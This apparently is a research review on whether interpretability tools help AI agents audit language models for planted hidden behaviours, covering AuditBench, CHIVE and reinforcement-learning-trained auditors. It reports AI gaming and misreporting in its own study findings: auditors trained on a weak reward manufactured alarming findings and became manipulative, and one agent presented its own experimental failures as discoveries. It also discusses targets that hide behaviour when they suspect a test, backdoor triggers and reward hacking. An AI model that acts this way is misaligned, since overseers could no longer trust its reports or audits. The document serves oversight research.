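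With language models, extra data is a weaker substitute for access to internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small classifiers to detect lies told by four open-weight models. They varied the number of training transcripts and how much of the model's internals each classifier was given. They scored each classifier by the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and the activations of a single layer, so a thirtyfold increase in data did not quite make up for one layer. Deeper layers then added 0.01 or less each.

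Data and access were partial substitutes here in Chen and Waggoner's sense. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised the score by about 0.17 without activations but by only 0.06 with them. Full access also added less where the reply text alone gave a higher score. It added 0.08 with the Gemma model, where the text alone gave 0.91, and 0.21 with Mistral, where the text alone gave 0.78.

The advantage carried over poorly to new situations. The classifiers had been trained on lies that a model was instructed to tell. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 on such lies to 0.67 on other kinds, and extra layers made the result worse for some kinds of lie. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no labelled examples of it, so the thirtyfold saving in data probably overstates the benefit in an audit.

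How much access helps also depends on what the auditor wants to know. When Goyal and colleagues estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, more queries helped much more than more access to the model, because the answer is a property of the outputs. They then simulated a developer who answers some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions detected this no better than chance, regardless of the amount of data or computation, and improved only with more access to the model.

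### Rare triggers and targets that recognise a test

Queries are less likely to reveal a behaviour when it is rare. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that acts exactly like a safe one except on certain trigger inputs. If a fraction ε of the test inputs are triggers, an auditor who tests at random needs about ln(1/η)/ε queries to find one with probability 1 − η. For a trigger rate of one in 10,000 and a 95% chance of success, the auditor needs about 30,000 queries. In the worst case, a more intelligent agent does no better. If the triggers are scattered at random, m questions hit one with a probability of at most m·ε, so at the same trigger rate an agent that asks 100 questions finds the behaviour at most 1% of the time.

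Triggers are often less arbitrary than this. AuditBench targets change their behaviour when the subject is AI legislation, or when the context suggests they are generating training data, and an agent with broad knowledge could guess both triggers. Stronger agents should raise the baseline on such targets but make little difference on those with random triggers.

Evidence from a model's internals could in principle avoid the problem of rare triggers. A probe is a classifier that detects from these internals whether the trigger condition is active. Srivastava shows that the number of samples an auditor with a probe needs depends on the probe's accuracy and the precision required, but not on how rare the trigger is in tests. This result assumes that the auditor already has a probe for the right condition and samples from real use, where the trigger may be common, but an investigator agent usually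 starts with neither.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) give a more direct demonstration for very simple networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, they calculated a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, this outperformed sampling that used the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and the advantage was larger for rarer events. The result shows that reading a model's internals can take much less computation than testing it. But the networks had random weights, so it doesn't show that today's tools achieve this for a trained language model.

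The extreme case is a target that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. If it recognises every test, talking to it gives no evidence of what it does in real use, and the baseline falls to what the agent could have guessed beforehand. But the target can behave differently in tests and real use only if its computation distinguishes the two situations, so its activations must contain some trace of the distinction. Finding that trace would not finish the audit, because harmless models may recognise tests too, and the agent would still have to discover what this target does when it suspects nothing.

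More capable targets could therefore make internal evidence valuable again, but only if concealment affects their words more than it affects the tools' output. In the invented example, suppose concealment lowers a strong agent's baseline from 0.8 to 0.2. If the tool is still informative on 60% of targets, the uplift from perfect use rises from 0.12 to 0.48. If concealment also cuts that share to 10%, the uplift is only 0.08.

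The little evidence from AuditBench is discouraging for the tools. When targets were trained more strongly against confessing, the average chat baseline fell from about 37% to 34%, while the white-box tools went from an average gain of about three points to a loss of nearly four. But these targets learned only to deny their behaviour and still displayed it in conversation, where the agent found it. None of the 14 behaviours depends on whether the target suspects a test, so the benchmark does not show how the tools would compare with conversation on a target that stops misbehaving when someone is watching.

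## How agents' use of tools and choice of experiments are improving

Claude Haiku 4.5, the investigator in AuditBench, came out in October 2025. Since then, agents have become much better at work that resembles an audit, in which they run tools, read the results and decide what to try next. If the usefulness gap comes from weak agents, this general progress should narrow it. But AuditBench's agents lost evidence by leaving tools unused, misreading output and failing to turn clues into hypotheses, and the skills needed to avoid these failures are improving at different speeds.

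### From prompted calls to practice on whole tasks

Early agents relied on a prompt that listed the available functions and the format for calling them. Ordinary software ran each call and added the result to the conversation. Developers then trained models on examples of correct calls, which made the format reliable but taught models little about when a call is useful. They have since moved to reinforcement learning on long tasks. The model works through a whole task with its tools, an automatic check scores the outcome, and training makes the actions that led to good outcomes more likely. A model can learn this way to make a call that helps only many steps later, as long as the check scores outcomes accurately.

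Scores on tasks that depend on tools rose quickly during 2026. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate ordinary computer programs, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Time per task fell from roughly 75 minutes to 40, which suggests fewer wasted steps, though a faster model would also finish sooner. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports a score of 31.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September. Its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 51.4% in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

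These scores are only weak evidence about whether agents will use the text-completion tool that AuditBench agents ignored in two thirds of runs. An agent can't fill in an online form without clicking on it, so training on such tasks quickly penalizes an agent that neglects its tools. But an investigator can always just chat with the target, and chat alone succeeds on about a third of targets. A count of finished tasks also doesn't distinguish missing tool calls from wrong or unnecessary ones.

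The evidence on persistence is better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models open-ended research problems and 40 hours of computing time on one GPU. GPT-5, a 2025 model, improved its solution after hour 30 in only 21% of runs, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. AuditBench agents often gave up on a tool after five to ten tries, and newer models should do this less.

Agents that make more tool calls don't always use the tools better. In most of the runs, a second model wrote and ran the code. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code itself, it started about three times as many training runs and scored its work about half as often, but its results were statistically indistinguishable from those with the second model.

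### Misread output and missing output

When an agent draws a false conclusion from a tool, it may have misread the output, or the output may have lacked information the agent needed. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, separated these causes for 15 scientific tools, mostly biological databases. An agent reaches such a database through an API, its interface for programs, and a wrapper, the code that turns the API into a tool for the agent. The researchers confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases, and traced 52 to the API and 25 to the wrapper. They recorded the agent misinterpreting a result only five times.

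In one case, the agent mistook a score from ChIP-Atlas, a database about gene regulation, for a general confidence rating. The documentation defines the score as −10·log10(Q), where Q measures statistical significance, so a score of 50 means that Q is 0.00001. A stronger model would probably get this right, but it couldn't fix a gap in another database, of antimicrobial peptides, whose website shows how likely each peptide is to be active but whose API omits those figures.

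The agent generally reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often did not mention that a list might be incomplete. AuditBench's filtered list of autoencoder features could mislead an investigator in the same way, because if the filter removes every feature about style, the list looks much like that of a target whose style is normal.

The share of agent errors is small partly because of how the failures were found. A language model proposed candidate failures by comparing documentation, interfaces and code, which works well for finding faulty interfaces but poorly for finding faulty reasoning. Singh and colleagues warn that the proportions are not representative. Their agent ran on a small Gemini model, so an agent running on a frontier model might well have misread less.

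Frontier models still misread evidence, sometimes in ways that matter for audits. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with too small a token budget, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' capabilities. AuditBench agents made almost the same mistake with honesty steering when they treated confessions caused by the steering vector as facts about the target. To avoid this mistake, an agent has to consider how its own tools or experimental setup could have affected the result.

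Agents also struggle with long, messy material. AA-Briefcase tests them on projects built from thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the top model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on just 3% of tasks. That standard is harsh, since one missed requirement fails the whole task, while an AuditBench run succeeds if one guess in ten is right. But on 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met half the requirements. An investigator with tens of thousands of feature labels has to sift through a similar amount of material, and the labels are harder to interpret than emails.

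### Choosing what to test

Some agents saw features about programming contests but never gave the target a task that would expose hardcoded answers, which was a failure in choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to measure skill at choosing experiments separately from coding. The model being tested describes experiments in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs them and reports the results. The eight tasks come from AI research, such as choosing data to train a model on, and each has a numerical score. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the human standard.

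To compare a model with the expert, Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score s of whichever did worse and calculate

compute multiplier = GPU time the expert needed to reach s / GPU time the model needed to reach s

If a model takes 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). For frontier models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Final scores, measured as improvement over a deliberately naive solution, have doubled every 14.6 months and show no acceleration. At these rates, models become 16 times as efficient in a year, but their final scores improve by a factor of only 1.8.

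The slower trend is probably the better guide for audits. Efficiency helps an investigator that would otherwise run out of budget before reaching the right answer. But the agents that read about a target's escalating enthusiasm and reported sycophancy misinterpreted what they had found, and being more efficient might only have led them to the same wrong answer sooner.

Agents also lag in some habits that an auditor needs. In the strongest human runs, participants first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An investigator that rarely repeats experiments could easily mistake one odd reply for a planted behaviour. Models are slowly getting better at predicting experiment results. They have closed about half the gap between a naive guess (the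 next score will equal the last) and the best accuracy that random noise allows, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it only in late 2030.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the submissions for originality, and it found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks may not have required one. This lack of originality hardly matters for AuditBench, because flattery and hardcoded test answers are well-known problems. It could matter more when auditing a real model with a fault that nobody has described yet.

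Epoch's later tests were less encouraging. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The 2025 investigator had failed in much the same way when it listed 139 behaviours but dropped the simple objective that explained them. General ability, as measured by Epoch's index of benchmark scores, was a poor guide to the results. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the index, but Fable 5.2 did 17 percentage points better on this work.

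The difference in feedback can explain the two sets of results. TasteVal returns a reliable score, usually within ten minutes, so a model that sticks with its first attempt soon gets scores showing that other attempts do better. On Epoch's tasks, the model has to judge its own work, and Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans.

OpenAI's agents are similarly uneven in the company's own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026),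 the Russian technology site iXBT also reports rates from the study of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and evaluate models in.

Monitoring a training run roughly resembles reading a tool's output, and building an evaluation roughly resembles designing a test for a suspected behaviour, so the 50-point difference fits the view that agents are better at interpreting results than at designing experiments. The comparison is loose, because the person who sets up a training run usually knows which readings would mean trouble. The success rates also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and OpenAI warns that this mix may have changed over time. Researchers seldom handed over the broadest choices. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents still did little high-level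 planning up to August.

Researchers could measure an investigator's choices more directly. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests models at points in recorded agent runs where the work could have gone in either of two directions. The model picks a direction without seeing what follows, and its score is the fraction of picks that match the branch with the better outcome. This method would suit auditing games, because the planted behaviour is known and each branch ends in a right or wrong verdict. For example, the investigator could choose between following up an autoencoder feature and continuing an unrelated line of questions.

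### Coding tools and activation readings

Most of this progress has come on tasks with quick, clear feedback, and coding is the best example. When a program fails a test, the agent sees an error within seconds and can try a fix. Models have also learned from vast amounts of code, documentation and discussion of bugs. But few people have used a sparse autoencoder, so models have seen few examples of how to interpret a noisy list of features carefully. An investigator that misreads a feature also gets no error. It asks questions about the wrong subject, gets normal replies, and can't tell whether the feature meant something else, the target is hiding the behaviour, or there was nothing to find.

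Naam makes a related objection to forecasts of AI progress in general. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks a machine can mark favour clear-cut tasks and so overstate what agents can do in messier work. A project in which 936 AI agents each carried out a study, some of them on interpretability, shows what can go wrong without a good check. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that when reviewers had only the manuscripts, agents frequently overstated null findings and overlooked errors in their code. Running the code caught flaws that AI reviewers had missed in the text. An investigator can rerun a logit-lens calculation just as easily, but this only confirms the numbers and doesn't show what they mean.

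Unfamiliarity with the tools may be the smaller obstacle. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2's skill with robots improved even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. So general progress can carry over to unfamiliar tools. But a robot gives quick feedback, because the agent can see whether an object is in the right place.

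On four of their tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function and the data for checking solutions, and told the model only that a hidden score existed. Without this feedback, the compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison with experts also puts the models at a disadvantage here, because the experts had worked with the score. But the newer model was 8 times as efficient as the older one with the score and about 9 times as efficient without it, so these results don't suggest that progress depends on having a score.

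Both models made substitutes for the missing score. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly held out part of its own training data, but results on that part often predicted the real score poorly. An investigator can also create some of its own feedback. If it suspects that a target hardcodes answers, it can give the target a programming task and read the code. This tests a particular suspicion but doesn't show whether the investigator has overlooked a more serious behaviour, and a real audit has no answer key to check against afterwards.

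Experts' judgement is a weak replacement for the answer key. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark (unrelated to TasteVal) has 92 pairs of proposals for safety research, and the correct answer for each pair is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher agrees with these answers 77% of the time, even though it selected cases on which people tend to agree. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time at its highest effort setting and 48% at its lowest, compared with 50% for guessing. Preferences like these would be a much noisier training signal than a failed software test.

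### Which losses should shrink

Agents' neglect of tools should decrease first, because agents have clearly become more persistent on long tasks and can learn persistence from any task that rewards it. In AuditBench, greater persistence would mainly help agents use the black-box tools, because most of the white-box tools return fixed output.

Agents should also misread results less often. A current frontier model would probably notice that a summary describes growing enthusiasm and look up what a score means. False leads that the tool creates may persist longer than these mistakes, since GPT-6 Astra mistook the effects of its own token budget for a discovery.

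Agents' ability to turn a clue into a hypothesis should improve most when the clue points to something models know well. Cheating on programming tests is now a familiar subject, so a strong model that saw features about programming contests might think of it almost at once. It is harder to predict what agents will do when several leads look equally good and they have no score to guide their choice, a situation in which they did poorly in Epoch's tests.

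The trend does not supply missing information, such as features that a filter removed or subjects that the 50 fixed prompts did not cover. The persistence and reasoning that help an investigator use its tools also help it in ordinary conversation, so better agents will not necessarily gain more from the tools.

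## Stronger models given the same interpretability tools

To find out whether the usefulness gap closes as agents improve, researchers need four success rates on the same targets: a weak agent's and a strong agent's, each with and without the tool. Suppose the weak agent succeeds in 35% of runs with conversation alone and 38% with the tool, while the strong agent succeeds in 70% and 73%. The strong agent does far better, but the tool adds three points for both, so the gap has not closed. What has to change is the uplift:

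change in uplift = (strong agent with tool − strong agent without) − (weak agent with tool − weak agent without)

The change in uplift from one model to another is harder to measure than a single uplift, because it combines the noise of four success rates: each model's with and without the tools. With AuditBench's 896 runs per setting, the standard error of that change would be up to 3.3 points, so chance could easily explain a change of less than about seven points.

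### Which of the four rates researchers have measured

AuditBench gives both rates for a weak agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was the investigator in every run. Sheshadri and colleagues released the targets and the agent, but nobody appears to have published a rerun with a stronger investigator and the same white-box tools.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, measured the same pair of rates with another modest agent, the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. Their targets were versions of Llama 3.1 8B with a planted medical bias, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients. The agent saw ten biased answers and had 15 turns to investigate before describing the bias. A judge scored the description from 1 to 5. Honesty steering, a sparse autoencoder and a relative of the logit lens all raised the score for the race bias, but honesty steering lowered the score for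 an age bias by 0.21. The agent saw the tool's output next to the first ten answers, so it had that evidence even if it never called the tool. Because the effect of steering depended on the bias even with the same agent, a comparison of weak and strong agents has to use the same targets for both.

Audits of real models involve stronger investigators but usually don't include the investigator's success rate without the tool. Anthropic often uses interpretability tools in the audits it describes in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. In a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of these case studies don't compare the tool's findings with what an investigator could conclude from the transcript alone. This makes it hard to tell how much the tool added.

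*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared auditor models without interpretability tools. Models of different sizes questioned targets about eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios, and a judge model scored the targets' safety from 0 to 100. Stronger auditors lowered the scores of both safe and unsafe targets. When a frontier model was added as auditor and judge, the auditor's effect on the scores (partial η², a measure of how much variation a factor explains) rose from 0.28 to 0.39, compared with 0.46 for the target. So even without interpretability tools, the choice of auditor can alter an audit's result nearly as much as the choice of target.

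Two further studies varied both the agent and the help it received, though the help did not draw on a target model's internals. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports how well five models found faults in a benchmark's tasks, with and without summaries of how agents had attempted those tasks. With the summaries, the share of known faults that Gemini 3.0 Flash identified exactly rose from 45.8% to 66.7%. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with the summaries than without them. The benchmark had only 50 tasks, but this result is the opposite of what we would expect if stronger models made better use of such help.

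In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 extra material for auditing coding agents with Petri. The material included transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, which raised the scores for reward hacking (unintended workarounds for impossible coding tasks) in all four pairings of auditor and target. In one pairing, the average rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. But the benchmark's abstract alone produced most of the same increase. The auditors seem to have benefited mainly from an idea about how to provoke the behaviour, and much less from evidence about the particular target. A test of a white-box tool needs a similar control, because the tool's instructions might also give the agent such an idea.

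### How CHIVE finds behaviours and their causes

The most direct test of interpretability tools with frontier agents is CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen et al., August 2026). Unlike AuditBench, CHIVE searches for odd behaviour that ordinary models already have, then identifies what in the prompt causes it.

The system runs a target model on thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags an unexpected behaviour if it occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for checking whether a single response shows the behaviour. An Opus agent then runs roughly 10 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and samples 30 new responses, and a classifier answers the yes-or-no question for each one.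 Finally, a judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case the target, Gemma 3 27B, had to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min. Gemma described randomNum(10, 2) as returning values from 2 to 9, but it returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters from max and min to a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

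Further edits ruled out other causes. Gemma still made the mistake 93% of the time when it was given the function without the rest of the script, and 73% of the time when a comment explained what each parameter did. When the parameters were named "upper" and "lower", the rate was 57%. Gemma evidently inferred a range from the names and relied on that instead of the arithmetic.

Each investigation provides up to two true and two false claims for testing the tools. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. With 30 responses each with and without the edit, the standard error of the change is at most 13 points, so noise alone would very rarely make a claim count as true. The false claims are also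 plausible, because each comes from a hypothesis that the Opus agent considered worth testing. After the researchers removed claims that were vague, hard to reproduce or based on several edits at once, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

### Three frontier agents with three tools

A predictor agent reads the original transcript and one claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. It can't talk to the target. If it has a tool, it can call it up to five times before answering. The activation oracle answers one question per call about any stretch of the transcript. The natural language autoencoder and the sparse autoencoder each cover up to 32 tokens per call, and the sparse autoencoder lists 15 features for each token.

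With this interface, the agent examines the transcript in which the behaviour occurred and decides where to look. This avoids a weakness of AuditBench, where most of the white-box output came from 50 fixed prompts.

The main measure is AUROC, the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more probable than a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5. These are the results for the claims about Gemma:

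| Predictor's information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor. Scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 changed by 0.01 or less, while Gemini's score fell by 0.14 with the natural language autoencoder and 0.05 with the sparse autoencoder. The accuracy results are similar. Opus 4.8's overall accuracy fell from about 73.5% with the transcript alone to 71.5% with the natural language autoencoder. Its accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while its accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%.

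Karvonen and colleagues tried several ways to make the tools work. They allowed between 2 and 10 calls and between 16 and 64 tokens per call, but the AUROC for Opus 4.8 never rose by more than 0.004. They also rewrote the prompts by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. Neither attempt produced any uplift. Fable 5's task was to improve the set-up, so its failure is little evidence of how well it would predict if it used the tools itself. The tools also failed to help with a second target, Qwen3-8B.

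The experiment gives rates with and without tools for three strong agents, but none for a weak one. The three have similar baselines, so the results can't show how uplift changes with ability. They do show that agents much more capable than Haiku 4.5 can get no uplift from tools they control themselves. Gemini's losses are recoverable, but the other two models mostly avoided such losses and still had no uplift.

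### What the output lacked

The predictors took the tools' output into account. Opus 4.8 changed its yes-or-no answer on between 8% and 16% of claims, depending on the tool, sometimes for good reasons. In the randomNum case, the natural language autoencoder described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the agent see that the names had misled it.

Other readings misled the agent. In one transcript from an earlier run, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default value of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and because xqc is one, the agent inferred that Gemma had picked a celebrity. It therefore lowered its probability that changing the default would change the behaviour, from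 0.56 to 0.32. In fact, changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

When Opus 4.8 changed an answer after reading the natural language autoencoder's output, it moved towards "this edit has no effect" more than 80% of the time. This made it more accurate on false claims and less accurate on true ones. An agent could learn to correct for this general bias, but that alone would not produce uplift, because AUROC depends only on how the predictor ranks the claims. The tools did not improve that ranking, and shifting every estimate by the same amount would not change it.

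Karvonen and colleagues then had Opus 4.8 search the autoencoder's descriptions for any explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. It found one for only 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. This search covered only the tokens the predictor had chosen to read. When the researchers extended it to every token in the transcripts, the figure rose to 1.2%, so even an agent that always picked the best tokens would almost never have found the answer stated explicitly.

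Weaker clues were common but mostly redundant with the transcript. A second judge found at least one supporting clue for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The frequency of these clues predicted the right answer with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for an agent that had read only the transcript. Combining the two raised the AUROC by 0.001. The problem therefore looks like missing information, because the tool's output contains some evidence but almost none that the transcript lacks. However, the calculation covered only one of the three tools and used only the frequency of clues. A stronger agent might learn more from how particular clues fit together.

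### Explanations that help weak models and mislead strong ones

Karvonen and colleagues came closest to the full comparison of weak and strong agents in a side experiment with written explanations. They trained targets to explain their own behaviour, using findings from CHIVE's investigations as examples. Five models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, then predicted the effects of edits, both with and without a target's explanation.

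Explanations from untrained targets did not improve predictions. Those from trained targets helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse. The trained targets' explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. A model that can't infer much from a long transcript may still gain from an unreliable explanation, but Opus 4.8 already predicted well, so believing a wrong explanation could hurt its predictions more.

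This matches Ryan Greenblatt's warning that a tool might help an agent only because the agent is weak. The same may not be true of every white-box tool, since these explanations came from the target's own replies and better explanations might help strong models too. But the experiment shows that a developer who tests a tool only with a small model can measure a real uplift that turns negative with a larger one.

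### How far the result reaches

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, cites CHIVE as evidence that current tools give agents no clear gains, and calls changing this an open challenge. But CHIVE's task is much narrower than an audit. The predictor could not question the target, edit the prompt or change the activations, because any of these would have revealed or closely approximated the answer being measured. This ruled out steering, as well as the follow-up questions that had made the sparse autoencoder useful in AuditBench's regulation case. A tool that is good at showing an agent where to look could therefore score zero on CHIVE.

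Karvonen and colleagues doubt that strong agents need much of this kind of help. They took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour, and described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 without the cause. For each behaviour, both models named the right cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. In one case, Opus 4.1 guessed in every attempt that a model had repeated a wrong answer because it had memorised a wrong label in training. But the two models were told which behaviour to explain, whereas an AuditBench investigator has to find the behaviour first. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may be useful for that.

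The kind of behaviour also matters. Narrow training often leaves traces of a subject that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as the secret word in the Taboo game, so an agent can look for concepts that seem out of place. In CHIVE, a feature of the prompt causes the behaviour, and the predictor has already read the prompt. A real model that learned a hidden goal during training could have out-of-place concepts in its activations, while one that misreads a parameter name probably would not.

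CHIVE's behaviours are also fairly simple, mostly coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer representation inside the model. They still see failure on simple, checkable behaviours as a discouraging sign for the harder ones.

Interpretability tools may also be more useful when the target model explains its behavior poorly. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of models with planted decision rules, varies whether a model explains its decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. Ordinary prompting matched or beat every white-box method when the explanations were truthful, but gradient-based attribution did better when they were false or absent. Gradient-based attribution measures how strongly each part of the input affects the output, so it addresses the causal question that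 activation readings left open in CHIVE. Even a lasting limit on activation readings might therefore not apply to every white-box tool.

Another objection is that anyone who can sample from the target could run the edit and see what happens. Interpretability tools should matter most when no such experiment is possible, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test without saying so. CHIVE can't measure success on such questions because nobody knows the right answers. But claims about what a model believed often imply a prediction. If an auditor concludes that a model bypassed a permission check because it thought the bypass was legitimate, the conclusion is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have respected the check. CHIVE tests predictions of this form, and the tools did not improve them.

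Some edits may have effects that nobody could predict, so the highest possible score is unknown. The predictors might already have been close to it, leaving the tools little to add. Two results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning visible, they also looked separately at the claims the predictor was unsure about. Its AUROC on those claims was only 0.78, compared with 0.87 overall, and the tools still did not improve it. The other result comes from models that learned to predict themselves.

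### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's claims to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model saw one of its own transcripts and predicted whether a given edit would change its behaviour. After training on roughly 37,000 and 40,000 claims, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 on investigations they had not seen. On the full set of claims, including vague ones that the researchers had excluded from the main test, they beat Opus 4.8 by 0.015 and 0.033. An agent can therefore predict these behaviours slightly better than Opus 4.8 did from the transcript, so the tools had at least some room to help.

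The skill carried over to a task the researchers had not trained for. They had the models judge moral disputes after a user had stated an opinion, then asked whether the verdict would have been different without it. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 9% of those where it had not. The figures for Opus 4.8 were 67% and 12%. The larger Qwen model improved much less, and recognised the opinion's influence in only 11% of the cases where it had changed the verdict.

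To test whether the models had improved by learning to consult their own internal states, which would be useful to an auditor, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. The training had apparently taught them how a particular target tends to behave, which an outside investigator could learn from the same examples without reading activations.

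## Training agents on auditing tasks

Two Qwen models learned to predict the effects of prompt edits by practicing on CHIVE's claims. An audit requires a long chain of decisions, all of which the agent has to learn from a score for the whole investigation. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 this way. The same small model was the investigator in AuditBench.

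### Finding a score that the auditor can't game

In the training environment, Haiku questions a target model over many turns, and training reinforces whatever behaviour earned Haiku a high score. Rosu and Wang wrote the hidden behaviours into the target's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, so they could create a new target by changing the prompt, without fine-tuning.

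The first reward was a score, derived from Petri, for how concerning a target's conduct looked, and the targets were ordinary production models. Haiku learned to manufacture alarming findings, which is unsurprising because the auditor writes half of the conversation being scored. Its investigations either degenerated into pressing targets for confessions or failed outright. The second reward was a pass or fail on targets with a planted behaviour. Haiku learned to state conclusions it hadn't established, and its questioning became aggressive and manipulative.

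Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and reward the better one. This pairwise reward was harder to game, probably because an unsupported claim looks weak next to an investigation that tested the same claim properly. It also lets the agent learn when both investigations succeed or both fail, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would score them equally.

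The best version spent half of its training on targets with nothing hidden. If every training target hides something, an auditor loses nothing by always being suspicious, and Rosu and Wang found that benign targets were necessary to keep false alarms rare. Excessive suspicion could make an auditor useless in real use, but AuditBench can't reveal it, because the agent knows that a behaviour is there and gets ten guesses. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models have a serious hidden behaviour and the auditor finds 35 of them. If it also raises a false alarm on 10% of the other models, it reports 95 false findings alongside the 35 real ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would report only about four false findings.

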